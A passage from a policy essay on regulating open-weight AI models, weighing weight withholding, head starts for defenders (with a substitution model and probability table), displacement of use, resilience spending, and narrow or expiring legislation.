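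Two past cases give some guidance on the second figure. Congress refused the FBI's request for domestic controls on encryption, and legislators responded to chip smuggling by proposing to track chips, which would mostly affect companies. Neither case involved a product that could kill large numbers of people, so both may understate how strongly governments would react to one. Mowshowitz's argument also depends on governments responding to such a product by policing computers, but they might find this too costly, or useless once copies were everywhere.

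### How much time a delay buys

Even a control that eventually fails can give defenders time to prepare. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that open models should ideally trail the leading ones by a year or two. If open models caught up, the post would require a "responsible disclosure" period, in which people could build a model into their defences before its weights became public. Security researchers do something similar when they tell a software maker about a flaw before announcing it.

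*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this choice mathematically. It compares keeping a model under its developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none. Skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute by stealing the weights, copying the model through distillation or using a foreign rival. The chance that a group has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes.

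Commey's illustration assumes that skilled attackers find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute, and releasing the model then would help the rest. With these numbers, withholding delays defenders more than the skilled attackers it is meant to stop. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than those attackers. Unskilled attackers, who would probably never have found a substitute, gain most from a release.

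For a head start to work, defenders have to finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders complete this work at speed μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With λ at 0.95, the formula gives:

| Length of head start | Defenders need 5 months on average (μ = 2.5) | Defenders need a year on average (μ = 1) |
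|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 20% |
| 6 months | 60% | 32% |
| 12 months | 70% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 51% |

The last row is below 100% because attackers may find a substitute no matter how long the developer waits. A head start helps quick defenders much more than slow ones, but three months is short even for them, and that is about the current gap between the best hosted and open-weight models. If a defence took five years on average, as one against a new pathogen might, the chance of success would be 17% at best. A government trying to delay such a threat long enough would also have to make substitutes harder to find, which would mean restricting much more than one company's model.

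After defenders find a flaw, somebody still has to write a fix, test it and install it on the affected machines. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects AI-assisted reports of software flaws and passes them to government and infrastructure operators. It has begun sorting reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws. Commey recommends tying a head start to milestones such as tested fixes and protected systems, instead of assuming that time alone will be enough.

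In his main scenario, a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication does best, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. He then varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities that each policy is right, because he chose the ranges himself. With narrower ranges, permanent control won in 8% of cases, and with wider ones in 32%. The results also depend heavily on how much benefit he assumes each kind of release brings. He says nobody has measured the quantities that matter most, including how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute.

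### Whether restriction moves use out of sight

A restriction may make surveillance more likely without making anyone safer if it moves users to channels that officials cannot see. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that limiting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to informal tools, offshore providers and illegal supply chains. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have also made it easy to run models at home.

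This evidence supports a weaker claim than Gomes's. The smugglers were evading limits on hardware, not on weights. The employees were breaking their employers' rules, and the survey counted suspected cases as well as proven ones. Home use grew while people could freely download open-weight models, so a ban did not cause it. The archive copying that followed Civitai's stricter rules is closer to what he describes, but it does not measure use.

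A restriction could even make some use more visible. No provider can see what a person does with a downloaded model at home. If a ban persuaded that person to use a hosted service instead, the provider could watch for misuse. Those who kept running models in secret would mostly be the determined ones, so officials would have fewer harmless users to sort through, but also fewer places to look.

Gomes's alternative may be no less intrusive. He would let weights circulate and build checks into chips that could confirm what software was running and limit unapproved workloads. He accepts that older hardware and civil liberties are difficult problems for this plan. If such chips went into personal computers, the checks would affect far more people than a ban on publication enforced through a few hosting sites.

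### Spending on defences instead

If capable models will spread whatever governments do, it makes sense to spend money on withstanding any harm they do, which Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that export controls can at best delay that spread. He cites a study of a 2007 American rule on sales of advanced technology to China, which found that the rule reduced the targeted imports in the short term but also pushed the affected Chinese companies to do more of their own research. He would have AI companies secure their own systems and watch for misuse by their customers. He would also let cheap open models spread so that ordinary people and firms can use them to detect fraud and attacks, since he thinks a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices.

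This is a reasonable plan for hacking, since every fixed flaw reduces what a leaked model can do and nobody has to search for copies, but it is slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported in August that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Anthropic was warning about GLM-5.3 the following month. Small organisations with old software may take much longer than that to protect themselves. Spending on defences against biological weapons is still useful, but these defences take much longer to build, so it is harder to treat that spending as a replacement for controls.

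### Limits that would keep a rule narrow

A rule that depends on covering only a few companies needs a fixed scope. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A definition based on a company's income and research budget, like the one in Anthropic's draft, would not have to expand each time training became cheaper. However, a small developer could build something equally dangerous without being covered, so legislators would have to decide in advance whether to accept that risk.

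Legislators could keep early controls from leading to broad ones by writing the tolerated leakage into the law. For example, a statute's stated purpose might be to keep the weights of the most capable models off public sites for six months after their hosted release. A leak in the seventh month would not count as a failure, and a single stolen copy in the second month need not count as one either. Without such a standard, officials can cite any copy as a reason for stronger powers.

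The law should also specify when it ends. In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the Drupal software project proposes that a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that the block would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or channel. Blocking Amazon's open-weight Ergo in December would probably have failed the second test, because anyone could download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under the same test, the law could lapse if foreign developers kept publishing comparable weights within the six months.

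An expiry date would make that easier, because the rule would end without anyone having to schedule a repeal. The effect depends on which part of the law expires. Suppose the 100 legislators in the earlier example have replaced the light ban with the strict one. If only the stricter enforcement powers expire, the law goes back to the light ban unless the legislators renew those powers, which they do by 60 to 40. If the whole law expires, the choice is between the strict ban and no ban, and renewal fails by 30 to 70. The legislators could then pass the light ban and tighten it again, but they would need a new majority each time.

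Expiry dates have had mixed results. In 2001 Congress gave investigators wider access to business records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, with an expiry date at the end of 2005. The National Security Agency later used the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the section several times, ended the bulk collection in 2015, and let the expanded power lapse in 2020.
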